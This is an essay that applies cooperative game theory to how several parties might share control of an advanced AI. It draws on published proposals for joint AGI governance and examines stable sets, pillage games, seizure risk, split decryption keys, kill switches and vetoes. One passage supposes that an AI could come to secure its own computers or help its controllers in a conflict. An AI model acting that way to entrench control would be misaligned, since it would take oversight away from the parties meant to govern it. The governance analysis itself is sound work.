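Suppose each pair of holders can agree on only one programme for the AI. The payoffs, which come from an example that Ray and Vohra discuss, are:

| Programme | Who can adopt it | A gets | B gets | C gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | A and B | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Q | B and C | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| R | A and C | 2 | 0 | 3 |

If the parties could pay one another, this would be the majority game with a prize of 5. A and B could adopt P, A could pay B 0.5, and each would have 2.5.

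Without payments, the core is empty because two players can always replace a programme with one they both prefer. B and C prefer Q to P, A and C prefer R to Q, and A and B prefer P to R.

There is no stable set either. A stable set couldn't contain two of the programmes, because one of any two dominates the other. It couldn't contain only one, because each programme dominates just one of the other two, as P dominates R but not Q. With transfers, Lucas needed ten players to construct a game without a stable set.

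Each programme also meets an objection that nobody can answer:

- Under P, B objects to A by proposing Q to C. A can only turn to C, and R would give A 2 instead of its present 3.
- Under Q, C objects to B by proposing R to A. B can only turn to A, and P would give B 2 instead of 3.
- Under R, A objects to C by proposing P to B. C can only turn to B, and Q would give C 2 instead of 3.

With money, the parties could deal with these objections by moving to 2.5 each, but here they can choose only among the three programmes.

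### Throwing value away

Theorists often assume that players can discard value even when they can't transfer it. A and B could then adopt P, and A could discard 1 of its 3, giving the division (2, 2, 0). Whether this counts as a possible solution depends on how much efficiency we require.

A division is fully efficient if nobody can gain without somebody else losing. It is weakly efficient if no alternative makes everyone strictly better off. The division (2, 2, 0) is only weakly efficient, because A could have 3 without anyone else losing. Even (0, 0, 0) is weakly efficient in this game, because every programme gives one party nothing, so none makes all three better off.

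Discarding value doesn't produce a stable set. Suppose a stable set contained (3, 2, 0), the full payoffs from P. It would have to leave out (0, 3, 2), which dominates (3, 2, 0), and include something that dominates (0, 3, 2). That could only be a version of R in which C gets more than 2. But A gets at most 2 from R and B gets nothing, so (3, 2, 0) dominates every version of R, and a stable set can't contain both.

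The same reasoning rules out the full payoffs from Q and R. The set would therefore need a version of Q to dominate (3, 2, 0) and a version of R, with more than 2 for C, to dominate (0, 3, 2). That version of R would also dominate the version of Q, since A gets nothing from Q and C gets at most 2, so the set would violate internal stability.

The bargaining sets do better, at least formally. *Bargaining Sets of Majority Voting Games* (Holzman, Peleg and Sudhölter, 2007) covers groups that choose one alternative by majority vote. Any majority can choose any alternative, and a deadlock gives everyone 0, the value of their worst alternative. One example is the voting paradox, where three voters rank three alternatives so that each alternative loses to another. If first, second and third choices are worth 3, 2 and 0, the payoffs are those of P, Q and R.

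They require only weak efficiency. The Davis–Maschler bargaining set for all three voters then contains only (0, 0, 0), because any voter who gets more faces an objection they cannot answer. Voters who get nothing can answer any objection by standing alone. Mas-Colell's larger bargaining set contains (2, 2, 0), (2, 0, 2), (0, 2, 2) and every division that can be reached from one of these by discarding more.

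To see why (2, 2, 0) is in Mas-Colell's set, suppose B and C propose Q. A and C can answer with R, which raises C from the promised 2 to 3 and lets A keep 2. A could not have given this answer if it had kept its full payoff of 3 from P.

If we require full efficiency instead, both bargaining sets are empty. Only the full payoffs from P, Q and R qualify, and the objections listed above have no answer in either version.

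Holzman and his co-authors compare discarded value to campaign contributions, which voters may make to get a candidate elected although they may not pay one another for votes. The comparison makes some sense for an election, but it is harder to see why A would give up a third of its benefit from an AI when B would gain nothing from it. A could also take the benefit back once the agreement was in place. And a solution that gives everyone 0 leaves the parties no better off than a deadlock would.

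### A compromise that everyone ranks third

Suppose the parties find a fourth programme, S, which gives each of them 1. They now vote on all four, and any two parties can choose any programme. S would lose a vote against any of the others. For instance, A and B both prefer P to S.

S nevertheless empties the Davis–Maschler bargaining set. S makes everyone better off than (0, 0, 0), so that division is no longer even weakly efficient, and every other division still meets a justified objection. With transferable utility, the bargaining set is never empty.

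At S, for example, C can object to A by proposing Q, which would give B 3 and C 2. A has to answer without C and offer B at least 3. Only Q gives B that much, and it leaves A with nothing.

Mas-Colell's bargaining set does contain S. In his version, A can answer with C's help by proposing R. C gets 3 instead of the promised 2, and A gets 2 instead of 1.

This makes the earlier complaint about leaders much more serious. If B and C adopted Q, C would have a strong reason to desert B for A, leaving B with nothing. B therefore has a reason to refuse C's proposal and stay with S. Mas-Colell's version takes this reason into account, so it is the better guide when the parties are considering a compromise they can't adjust with payments.

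The parties could also draw lots. *Bargaining Sets of Voting Games* (Peleg and Sudhölter, 2004) examines plurality voting, in which the alternative with the most votes wins and chance breaks ties. If A, B and C each vote for a different programme from the original three, each programme has a one-third chance of winning and each party's expected payoff is (3 + 2 + 0)/3 = 5/3. The lottery has the same effect as S. It rules out (0, 0, 0), but any two parties can do better by agreeing on a programme, since even a second choice is worth 2. The Davis–Maschler bargaining set is empty again.

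The lottery is much more stable if first choices are worth more than twice as much as second choices. If they are worth 5 and 2, for example, each party expects 7/3 from the lottery. No pair will abandon it for a particular programme, because one member would get only 2, so the lottery is in the core. Parties who care strongly about their own favourite programme may therefore be able to settle on a random choice, even if they cannot compensate one another.

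### Four founders and too many programmes

Holzman and his co-authors prove that, if we accept weak efficiency, Mas-Colell's bargaining set is never empty when a group votes on five or fewer alternatives. With more alternatives, it can be empty.

Peleg and Sudhölter had found the first example, with four voters and ten alternatives. It settled a question that had long been open, namely whether Mas-Colell's set could be empty in a finite game where coalitions lose nothing by merging. Six alternatives turned out to be enough. In this smaller example, four founders rank programmes K, L, M, N, X and Y from best to worst, and any three founders can choose:

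| Founder | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 1 | K, L, Y, X, M, N |
| 2 | N, K, Y, X, L, M |
| 3 | M, N, Y, X, K, L |
| 4 | L, M, X, N, Y, K |

Suppose they adopt K, and allow for the possibility that some founders discard part of their benefit.

1. Founders 2, 3 and 4 prefer N and object. The only possible answer is for 1, 3 and 4 to choose M. But 1 ranks M fifth, so the answer works only if 1 now gets no more than M would give it.
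2. The proposal to choose M is itself an objection to the original division. The only possible answer is for 1, 2 and 4 to choose L. But 2 ranks L fifth, so 2 must now be getting no more than L would give it.
3. Founders 3 and 4 rank K fifth and last. All four founders are therefore getting no more than their fifth choice, and all four would be better off with X.

So the division isn't even weakly efficient. Similar arguments rule out divisions based on the other programmes. Each objection has an answer only if somebody is getting very little. When every objection has an answer, the founders could all gain from a different agreement.

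In the ten-alternative game, having four copies of each founder, all with the same preferences, ensures that Mas-Colell's bargaining set is non-empty, while the Davis–Maschler set stays empty however many copies there are. But the proof uses a division in which three of every four founders get no more than their worst programme would give them, so the result is poor evidence that large groups find it easier to agree.

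An odd number of voters doesn't guarantee a solution either, but the known proof of this uses at least 453 alternatives and an enormous number of voters. When three holders choose from a short list of programmes, Mas-Colell's set always contains at least one outcome, though they may have to waste part of the benefit to reach it.

Besides Serrano and Shimomura's extension of the kernel to parties who can't pay one another, there is another that Kalai's work made possible. Greco, Malizia and colleagues (2014) describe it in *Non-Transferable Utility Coalitional Games via Mixed-Integer Linear Constraints*, but note that theorists still debate the right definition. One of Kalai's measures of excess is how much a coalition could gain if all its members gained equally. A division is in the kernel if no feasible transfer from one player to another would improve the ordered list of excesses.

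In the game with P, Q and R, all three programmes pass this test. Under P, B could gain by joining C and A could not, but A can't transfer anything to B. If A discarded some of its benefit, it would help nobody and increase the excesses of coalitions that include A. So P is in the kernel even though B has an objection that A can't answer. Without transfers, the kernel need not lie inside the bargaining set, and a programme may be in the kernel only because the parties can't make the transfer that would correct the imbalance.

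### When holdings add to power

In the games discussed so far, a party's power has not depended on how much of the prize it held. In 2006 James Jordan introduced pillage games, in which players' holdings help them to take more. Rowat and Kerber (2014) set out and extend his model in *Sufficient conditions for unique stable sets in three agent pillage games*.

A pillage game assigns each coalition a power that depends on its members and on what they hold. Adding a member or increasing a member's holdings never makes a coalition weaker, and increasing every member's holdings makes it stronger. One division dominates another if the players who would gain by moving from the second to the first are more powerful, given what everyone holds under the second, than those who would lose, while players whose shares would stay the same are neutral.

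In the simplest version, "wealth is power", a coalition's power is the sum of its members' holdings. If A has 0.6, B has 0.3 and C has 0.1, A can take everything, because its power of 0.6 exceeds B and C's combined 0.4.

With three players, this game has exactly one stable set. It consists of (1, 0, 0), (1/2, 1/2, 0) and (1/2, 1/4, 1/4), together with the versions of each in which the players change places. That makes nine divisions, which we can find as follows:

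1. At (1, 0, 0), B and C have no power to take anything from A. At (1/2, 1/2, 0), A and B are equally powerful, and C would add nothing to either side. No division dominates these, so they form the core and must be in any stable set.
2. If one player has more than 1/2 but less than everything, that player can take the rest. A division in the core therefore dominates this one.
3. If all three have less than 1/2, any two can take what the third has and share the prize equally. A division in the core dominates this one too.
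4. That leaves divisions in which one player, say A, has exactly 1/2 and the other two share the rest. If B has more than C, B can take C's share and reach (1/2, 1/2, 0). If C has more, C can do the same to B. Only (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) remains.
5. No division in the core dominates (1/2, 1/4, 1/4), so it must be in the stable set. The three versions of it don't dominate one another, because each would require a player with 1/4 to take from a player with 1/2.

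(Rowat and Kerber's summary of Jordan's general result leaves out the last kind of division, but they include it when they discuss three players.)

Harsanyi's criticism of stable sets seems to apply here. At (1/2, 1/4, 1/4), A is stronger than C and could take C's quarter while B stayed neutral. A would then have 3/4 and could take B's quarter as well. But B can foresee this and side with C from the start, which gives the two of them as much power as A. Jordan proved that stable sets are still stable when neutral players look ahead in this way. Ray and Vohra explain why. If the coalition that moves first must be stronger than everyone who will eventually lose, it could have gone straight to the final division, so farsighted dominance is the same as ordinary dominance.

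The exact shares depend on how holdings turn into power. If a coalition's power is the sum of the square roots of its members' holdings, (2/3, 1/6, 1/6) replaces (1/2, 1/4, 1/4). Each additional unit of holdings then adds less power than the one before, so A needs more of the prize to balance the other two. For some other power functions, no stable set exists.

### Numbers as well as wealth

In another of Jordan's games, each member adds a fixed amount v to a coalition's power as well as whatever that member holds. With a prize of 1 and three players, the stable sets are:

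| Power from each member, v | Stable set |
|---|---|
| 0 | The nine divisions above |
| More than 0 but less than 1 | None |
| 1 | One player takes everything, or two share equally |
| More than 1 | Two players share equally |

Suppose v is 0.2. A balances B and C when A has 0.6 and they have 0.4 between them, since both sides then have a power of 0.8. If B has more than C, B can keep taking from C, without involving A, until the division is (0.6, 0.4, 0). C then has nothing left and is neutral, so A can take everything from B. A stable set would need to contain a division at which B stops taking from C, and there isn't one. So even a slight advantage from numbers removes the only kind of division in which all three players get something.

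If v is greater than 1, two players with nothing can overpower one who has everything, so the core is empty, as in the ordinary majority game. Rowat and Kerber prove that every three-player pillage game with an empty core has the three equal-split pairs as its only stable set, provided that power doesn't depend on who the players are. The discriminatory stable sets of the ordinary majority game disappear here because the richer of two players can take from the other. If such a set fixes C's share at 0.2, and A has 0.5 and B has 0.3, then A can take from B while C stays neutral, so one division in the set would dominate another.

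More generally, Rowat and Kerber show that a three-player game has at most one stable set, containing no more than 15 divisions, if power satisfies three conditions. Power must not depend on the players' identities, must change continuously with their holdings, and must increase whenever a coalition gains a member who has some power alone.

Real parties usually differ in strength before they divide anything. Kerber, Rowat and Yoshihara (2023), in *Asymmetric majority pillage games*, give each player a different fixed strength and add it to that player's holdings. When the core is empty, the only possible stable set is still the three equal-split pairs. Unlike unequal votes in the apex game, which could give the stronger partner a larger share, unequal strength doesn't do so here.

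If the strengths differ too much, however, no stable set exists. Suppose B and C hold 1/2 each and A has nothing. A alone can take C's half if A's strength is greater than C's strength plus 1/2. The equal-split pairs are therefore stable exactly when no player's strength exceeds another's by more than half the prize. If A, B and C have strengths of 2, 1.8 and 1.6, the equal-split pairs are stable. If C's strength is 1.4 instead, A can take C's half and no stable set exists. The core is empty in both cases, because B and C together can overpower A, the strongest player, even when A holds the whole prize.

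Kerber and his co-authors also study the games in which the core isn't empty. Each has at most one stable set, and only special cases have a stable division that gives all three players something.

### When a share of an AI would bring power

A share of the AI's income needn't bring power over the other holders. If each party has one vote no matter how much it earns, the ordinary majority game is the better model, although a party could still spend its income to persuade the others.

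Computing time could bring power. A party with more hours on the system might use them to plan its negotiations, find weaknesses in the other parties' security or build a better AI for itself. Greater weight in the AI's objective might also bring power if the holders rely on the AI's advice about later changes, since an AI that gives more weight to A's interests could recommend changes that benefit A.

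Voting rules can produce the same effect without any misuse of the AI. Suppose the parties have votes in proportion to their current shares, a majority of the votes cast can redistribute the shares, and anyone whose share wouldn't change abstains. This is the "wealth is power" game. A party with 51 percent could take everything in a single vote, but a party with 50 percent would fail if the other two both voted against it.

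The pillage model assumes that taking uses up no resources and does no damage, and that everyone knows in advance who would win. Rowat and Kerber give the example of merchant ships that surrender to pirates without a fight. The holders of an AI might be much less certain who would win, since they may not know how much an extra hour of computing time would help in a conflict. Fighting over the AI could also damage it. A party with a small advantage might then leave the others alone, even though the model allows it to take everything.

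For these reasons, relying on an exact balance such as (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) would be unwise. But in every three-player pillage game, a party that is more powerful than the other two combined can take whatever they have. Equal votes won't prevent this if the stronger party can act without a vote.

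## Choosing a rule for a jointly held AI

Three holders with equal votes are a simplification. The published proposals for joint control of advanced AI involve more parties and unequal votes, and they divide several kinds of control at once.

### Proposals for joint control

Most of these proposals concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual work people can do. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* that only one institution in the world, jointly supported by its member states, should be allowed to develop advanced AI.

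Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) examines the voting rules of Intelsat, which the US and its allies founded in 1964 to run a global system of communications satellites. Members had votes in proportion to their use of the system. The US started with 60.1 percent of the votes and could never fall below 50.5 percent, so nothing could pass without it. But fourteen kinds of important decision needed another 12.5 percent from other members. If the members couldn't agree within 60 days, this extra requirement fell to 8.5 percent for some of these decisions, including budgets and launches. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5 percent, so the European members could delay such a decision but not block it forever. In practice, the members made most decisions unanimously. A new agreement in 1973 capped the US share at 40 percent.

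That paper left the voting shares of an AGI project to future work, and Forethought's 2026 proposal supplies them. The US would have 52 percent of the equity, and eight other founding members (the UK, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) would share 15 percent. Another 10 percent would go to countries that keep to the project's rules, and the other 23 percent would be for sale. Votes follow equity, except that companies that buy equity get no votes. Most decisions need a simple majority. Major ones, such as what to align the AI to, need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders. Forethought says the main idea is to give other countries real influence over a few decisions while the US runs the project day to day.

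On routine matters, the US can secure the whole prize alone, so there is nothing to divide. On major ones, it has a veto. The nine founders have 67 percent of the votes, just enough to pass a major decision, but each of the other eight founders could become replaceable once outside countries have bought votes. If the US is the only party with a veto, the only allocation in the core gives it everything.

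The draft treaty in the proposal's appendix requires only two-thirds of the votes for major decisions, without the separate consent of the founders. If companies bought the whole 23 percent, and the project counted only the other 77 percent as votes, the US would have 52/77 of the votes, or 67.5 percent, and could make even major decisions alone.

The founders would also have forms of control other than votes. Each would hold part of the encrypted model, and any six of the nine could decrypt it together, so the US would have no more power over decryption than New Zealand. No founder could veto decryption, so if decrypting the model were worth 1 to the group that did it, the core would be empty. The data centres would also have kill switches within reach of every founder's leadership. If any founder could use them alone, each would have a veto over running the AI. A founder's bargaining power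 therefore depends on whether a dispute would be settled by voting, by control of the decryption keys or by use of the kill switches.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a veto for every party. The US and China would be the first members of the agreement's Executive Council, and either could veto decisions of its technical body. But the treaty would restrict dangerous AI development, so there would be no shared AI to divide.

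Nobody seems to have applied stable sets, the bargaining set or the kernel to the control of an AI. The nearest work concerns credit and payment. *Graph Neural Networks, Deep Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Topic Modeling* (2025) lists all three among the common solution concepts for groups of learning agents. Garrido-Merchán discusses how to divide credit among such agents, and *In-Context Credit Assignment via the Core* covers payments to creators. The clauses and calculations below apply the theory to control of an AI, but nobody has tested them on a real agreement.

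They return to three founders with equal votes, any two of whom can act.

### Turning the solutions into clauses

The simplest clause gives each party a third of the computing time, a third of the income and a third of the weight in the AI's objective. This equal split is the nucleolus, and the kernel and the bargaining set give the same split when all three partners stay together.

The bargaining set also suggests a waiting period. A rule could require two parties who want new terms to publish them and wait 60 days, while the third is free to make either of them a better offer. The theory assumes that people won't act on a proposal that somebody can counter, and the wait makes that assumption more realistic.

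The parties could apply the symmetric stable set as a rota. A and B run the AI for four months and share its benefit equally, then B and C do the same, then C and A. Over a year each party gets a third of the benefit. The rota is an addition to the theory, which doesn't determine which pair forms or when another pair should replace it.

A rota also requires people to hand over power. Suppose that each time a handover falls due, there is a 10 percent chance that the pair in charge refuses and stays for the rest of the year. A then expects 0.335, B 0.365 and C only 0.30, because C has to wait for the first handover. Turns of equal length may also differ in value. If the AI is improving quickly, the last four months could be worth more than the first four. Shorter turns would reduce this problem, but an AI whose aims change every week may not finish anything.

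The discriminatory stable sets lead to a clause under which A and B direct the AI, C always gets a fixed share c, such as 0.2, and A and B agree on how to divide the rest. C might accept this if it wanted income or computing time but didn't want to help run the system. The theory doesn't determine c, so the parties would still have to bargain over its value and over who takes C's role.

Any two parties that break a clause can gain whatever the third has under it. With equal thirds, that is 1/3. During A and B's turn in the rota, A and C could gain 1/2 by pushing B out. If C has a guarantee of 0.2 and the rulers have 0.4 each, the rulers could gain 0.2 by cutting C off, but either ruler and C could together gain 0.4 by removing the other ruler. A and B may overlook this larger gain if they concentrate on deciding what to allow C.

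| Clause | Does the concept behind it always give an answer? | Does it settle everyone's share? | Equal treatment | Most that two parties can gain by breaking it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal thirds | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1/3 |
| Rotating pairs | No, some larger games have no stable set | Yes, once the order is fixed | Over a full cycle, if turns are equally valuable | 1/2 |
| Two rulers, 0.2 for the third | No, for the same reason | Only C's | No | 0.4, if the rulers share equally |

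The possibility that no stable set exists could matter if the three holders admit new members. Nisan proposes a generalization of the stable set that always exists because it allows players to have different beliefs. This is a reasonable way to describe a dispute, but it isn't much use for writing an agreement, which should give the parties the same beliefs about what will happen.

In larger groups, the bargaining set and the kernel may contain many divisions, but the nucleolus still gives exactly one. Iñarra and colleagues report a theorem, proved by Sobolev in 1975, that gives another reason to use the nucleolus. Suppose the parties want a rule that always gives a single answer and doesn't depend on their names, the unit of account or fixed sums they already own. If they also want consistency, one of the requirements in Peleg's argument for the kernel, only the nucleolus meets all these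 conditions in every game (strictly, the version that doesn't impose each player's individual minimum). For three equal parties, many other rules also give a third each, so the choice matters only when the parties differ.

### When one party contributes more

Suppose A brings extra computing power that raises the total benefit from 1 to 1.3. Should A get more than a third?

Under the nucleolus, it depends on whether A can take the computers back. If it can, any coalition with A can secure 1.3, while B and C can still secure only 1. When the core of a three-party game is empty, A's share in the nucleolus is

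[v(ABC) + v(AB) + v(AC) − 2v(BC)] / 3,

as long as the same formula gives nobody a negative share. Here it gives A 0.633 and the others 1/3 each, so A receives the whole 0.3 that it added. But if any two parties can go on using the computers without A's consent, every pair can secure 1.3, and each party gets 0.433. A has added 0.3 and gets back only 0.1. It would then refuse to contribute anything that cost it more than a third of the benefit. An agreement should therefore state who owns each contribution and what happens to it when its owner leaves.

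Under the formula, A's share rises, as it should, whenever a coalition that includes A becomes more productive, though this can fail with four parties.

Suppose A and B each own a data centre, and C and D each own a trained model. One data centre and one model together earn 1, so all four parties earn 2, and any three earn 1 because one asset is left unpaired. The nucleolus gives each party 1/2. C then redesigns its model so that it can make some use of both data centres at once. A, B and C can now earn 1.5 without D, and nothing else changes. The nucleolus now gives A and B 3/4 each and C and D 1/4 each, so C has halved its own share by improving its model.

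This happens because A, B and C now need D less, so D's share falls. But each data centre can work with either model on the same terms. If C asked for more than D, A and B would prefer to work with D, so C has to accept the lower share too.

Any rule that always picks a core division when one exists can leave an owner with less after a coalition it belongs to becomes able to earn more. In the original game, the core consists of the divisions in which each model owner gets some amount t between 0 and 1 and each data centre owner gets 1 − t. Suppose the rule picks a t below 1, and A, B and C then become able to earn the full 2 without D. The only core division is now 1 each for A and B and nothing for C or D, so C loses the 1 − t it had. If the rule picks t = 1 instead, A starts with 1. Suppose A, C and D then become able to earn 2 without B. The only core division is now 1 each for C and D,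 so A is left with nothing.

The Shapley value avoids this because it averages what each party adds, so making a coalition more productive can only help its members. After C's redesign, A, B and C would each get about 0.54 and D would get 0.375. But A and D would have about 0.92 between them and could earn 1 by leaving together. So the parties have to choose between a rule that always rewards improvement and one that gives nobody a reason to leave.

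Garrido-Merchán describes a related choice for groups of AI agents. If we pay agents for their average contribution, we pay some who aren't needed. If we pay them according to their bargaining power, agents who can replace each other may get nothing. The first rule seems better when the aim is to encourage investment, and the second when the main danger is that someone will leave.

Whether the parties sign one agreement or several also matters. A linear rule gives each party the same total whether they divide the gains from two projects separately or together. *In-Context Credit Assignment via the Core* notes that the egalitarian least core, which picks a division from the least core, has all the usual properties of the Shapley value except linearity. The nucleolus isn't linear either, so under both rules a party's total can depend on whether the projects are divided separately or together.

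Suppose the AI can be used for two projects. The first earns 1 whenever both A and B take part, and the second earns 1 whenever any two parties do. With separate agreements, the nucleolus splits the first project equally between A and B and the second equally among all three, so A and B get 5/6 each and C gets 1/3. If one agreement covers both projects, A and B can secure 2 together, but either of them can secure only 1 with C. The nucleolus then gives A and B 1 each and C nothing. C loses its third of the second project because A can no longer leave B for C there without also giving up the first project. The Shapley value gives C 1/3 either way. So under the nucleolus, a party with less to offer has reason to keep separate projects in separate agreements.

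### The cost of checking a division

An agreement based on one of these concepts is useful only if the parties can check whether a division satisfies that concept. In *On the Complexity of Core, Kernel, and Bargaining Set*, Greco, Malizia and colleagues (2008) asked how the computation needed for this check grows with the number of players when a short formula or network determines the coalitions' values.

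To prove that a division isn't in the core, it is enough to name one coalition that could do better. Anyone can check the example quickly, but finding it may require a search through an enormous number of coalitions. In the language of computer science, checking the core is co-NP-complete. The kernel is harder, because one has to find the largest excess on each side for every two players. Checking it is Δ₂ᴾ-complete, which roughly means that it takes a series of such searches, each of which can depend on the results of the last. The bargaining set is harder still. To show that a division fails, one has to find an objection and then show that every possible answer fails too, which is a search inside a search. This makes the problem Π₂ᴾ-complete. (These rankings assume, as most computer scientists do, that the classes really are different.)

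The results describe the worst case. Greco and colleagues show, for example, that checking the kernel takes a manageable amount of time if a coalition's value is the sum of the values of the links between pairs of its members, those values aren't too large, and the network of links is close to a tree. They also point out that the difficulty disappears, rather artificially, if someone has already listed the value of every coalition. For a large group the list would be impractically long, since thirty parties can form more than a billion coalitions. But three parties can form only seven and the nine founders in Forethought's scheme can form 511, so a laptop could handle either list.

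For three parties, people can check the nucleolus by hand. Iñarra and colleagues give a test that Elon Kohlberg published in 1971. One first checks whether the coalitions with the largest excess are balanced, meaning that each can be given a positive weight so that the weights of the coalitions containing any one player add up to 1. One then adds the coalitions with the next largest excess and checks again, and so on. At equal thirds, the three pairs have the largest excess, and they are balanced with a weight of 1/2 each. The collection stays balanced when the three single players are added, so equal thirds passes the test.

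The parties will have much more trouble agreeing on the values to put in the list. Nobody knows exactly what B and C could do with the AI if A's engineers left, and A has an obvious reason to give a low estimate.

### When a seizure might be final

Equal thirds depend on an excluded party being able to win back one of the other two. This is plausible for satellites or a shared company, since there will usually be another vote, but it may not be true of a very capable AI. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues that the first AGI project could become a de facto world government, because the project's board would probably have the final say over what the AI aligns to. Two parties who controlled such a board might be able to shut out the third permanently.

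Suppose two parties seize control and split the benefit equally. With probability p their control is final. Otherwise the excluded party answers, replaces one of the two at random, and the new pair keeps control. Ignore whatever they earn during the struggle. A member of the first pair gets 1/2 if the seizure is final. If it isn't, the member has an even chance of staying in and getting 1/2, which is worth 1/4. So each of them expects

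p/2 + (1 − p)/4.

This is more than the 1/3 they get from equal thirds if p is greater than 1/3. Any chance of permanent control above one in three therefore makes equal thirds unstable for parties who care only about their average payoff. Parties who dislike risk would need a higher chance, since they might end up with nothing.

The party left out expects (1 − p)/2. If p is 0.1, that is 0.45, while each of the original pair expects only 0.275, so nobody would want to be part of the first move. Once p is above 1/3, each of the pair expects more than the party left out. Each party then has a reason to act before the other two do, even if it would have been happy with a third.

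One assumption makes a large difference here. The calculation lets the first excluded party answer but gives no answer to the party it replaces. Suppose instead that whoever is outside can always try again, and that each new pair has the same chance p of making its control final. Let V be what a member of the current pair expects. The outsider gets in with probability 1 − p and is then in the same position as any other member, so it expects (1 − p)V. The three expectations must add up to 1:

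2V + (1 − p)V = 1, so V = 1/(3 − p).

This is greater than 1/3 for every p above 0.

| Chance that control becomes final | A member expects, with one answer | A member expects, if the struggle continues |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.275 | 0.345 |
| 1/3 | 0.333 | 0.375 |
| 1/2 | 0.375 | 0.400 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

In a continuing struggle, a party that loses its place can return, so being replaced does it less harm. The first pair keeps an advantage because it has the first chance to lock the others out. At p = 0.1 this advantage is only about 0.01, and a small loss from fighting would remove it. But the threshold of 1/3 depends on what happens after the first answer, so it is not a reliable safety margin.

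The value of p may also change over time. While the AI is weak, two parties who rewrite its instructions probably can't stop the third from reversing the change. They might be able to if the AI later becomes good enough to secure its own computers or to help its controllers in a conflict. An equal split that has lasted for years could then fail suddenly, even if no party's aims have changed.

### Changing the game

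The solution concepts take what each coalition can secure as given, but the founders of an AI project could change that before it starts. If C fears that A and B will seize the AI, a lock that they can't open without C would help C much more than a larger share on paper.

Forethought's split model and kill switches serve this purpose, and are meant mainly to stop the US from taking over the data centres once the project has built AGI. In the calculation above, split keys lower the chance that a seizure becomes final, and a kill switch reduces the value left to seize. If a seizure destroys a tenth of the AI's value, it is worthwhile only if p is above 0.48 with only one answer, or above 0.3 if the struggle continues. If it destroys a third or more, the two parties have at most 2/3 to share, which they had already, so they gain nothing even when success is certain.

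When there are only three founders, a two-thirds rule for the keys requires just a bare majority of two, whereas with nine founders it requires six, one more than a bare majority. If any two of the three founders can decrypt the model, C has no protection against A and B. C would need a rule that requires all three keys, but then one party could disable the AI by refusing to cooperate or by losing its key.

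The same problem affects votes. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) suggests simple majorities for low-risk, reversible decisions, such as a change to reporting requirements, and supermajorities for decisions that might be irreversible, such as using a newly trained model inside the project or restarting training after a pause. This distinction is sensible because the argument for equal thirds is weakest where nobody can undo a decision. With three equal parties, though, the only supermajority is unanimity, so any two could manage the AI's schedule, but changing its objective, security or access list would need all three.

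A financial penalty could also help deter parties from seizing the AI. Zou and colleagues describe a relaxation of the core, due to Shapley and Martin Shubik, that can be read as charging each member of a departing coalition a fixed amount. In the majority game, the smallest charge that makes any division stable is 1/6 of the total value. Suppose each party deposits a sixth of the AI's value with an outsider and loses it by joining a seizure. Two parties who break an equal split then gain 1/3 between them and lose 1/3 in deposits, so equal thirds is the only division in the core. This could work for an AI that earns an ordinary income, but no deposit would be large enough for one that might decide who governs the world, and the parties who had seized it might take their deposits back.

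Unanimity also has a drawback. It gives every party a veto, so the core contains every possible division and doesn't help the parties choose one. They would have to use a theory of bargaining instead. Garrido-Merchán gives two standard solutions, both based on what the parties get if they fail to agree. The Nash solution maximizes the product of their gains over that fallback, and the egalitarian solution maximizes the smallest gain. If the fallback is nothing for everyone, both solutions give each party a third. If A could by itself build a weaker AI worth 0.2, both give A 0.467 and the others 0.267 each.

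The fallback depends on what kind of veto the parties have. A veto that only blocks changes protects whoever benefits from the existing instructions, while the power to switch the AI off gives even a party with a small share a strong threat. A party that fears exclusion might want this power, but it would also let any one party demand better terms every year by threatening a shutdown. The founders could reduce this danger by letting one party pause the AI only for a limited time and for stated safety reasons, but someone would then have to judge whether those reasons were genuine.

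All these protections depend on the rule for changing the agreement. Forethought's draft treaty counts amendments among the major decisions, which need two-thirds of the votes. With three equal founders, A and B could repeal a clause that required C's consent and then do what it had prevented. The amendment rule has to be at least as strict as the strictest clause it can change. C would still be safer holding a key that the other two need, because they can't take it away by voting.

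The draft treaty is also temporary. The parties would agree on permanent arrangements within five years of developing AGI, or by 2045 if that came sooner. Intelsat also began with temporary arrangements, and the US accepted a much smaller vote in the permanent ones. But two Intelsat members couldn't have used the satellites to exclude the rest from those negotiations. If an AI might make that possible, the founders should settle the permanent rules for keys, vetoes and amendments before they build it.
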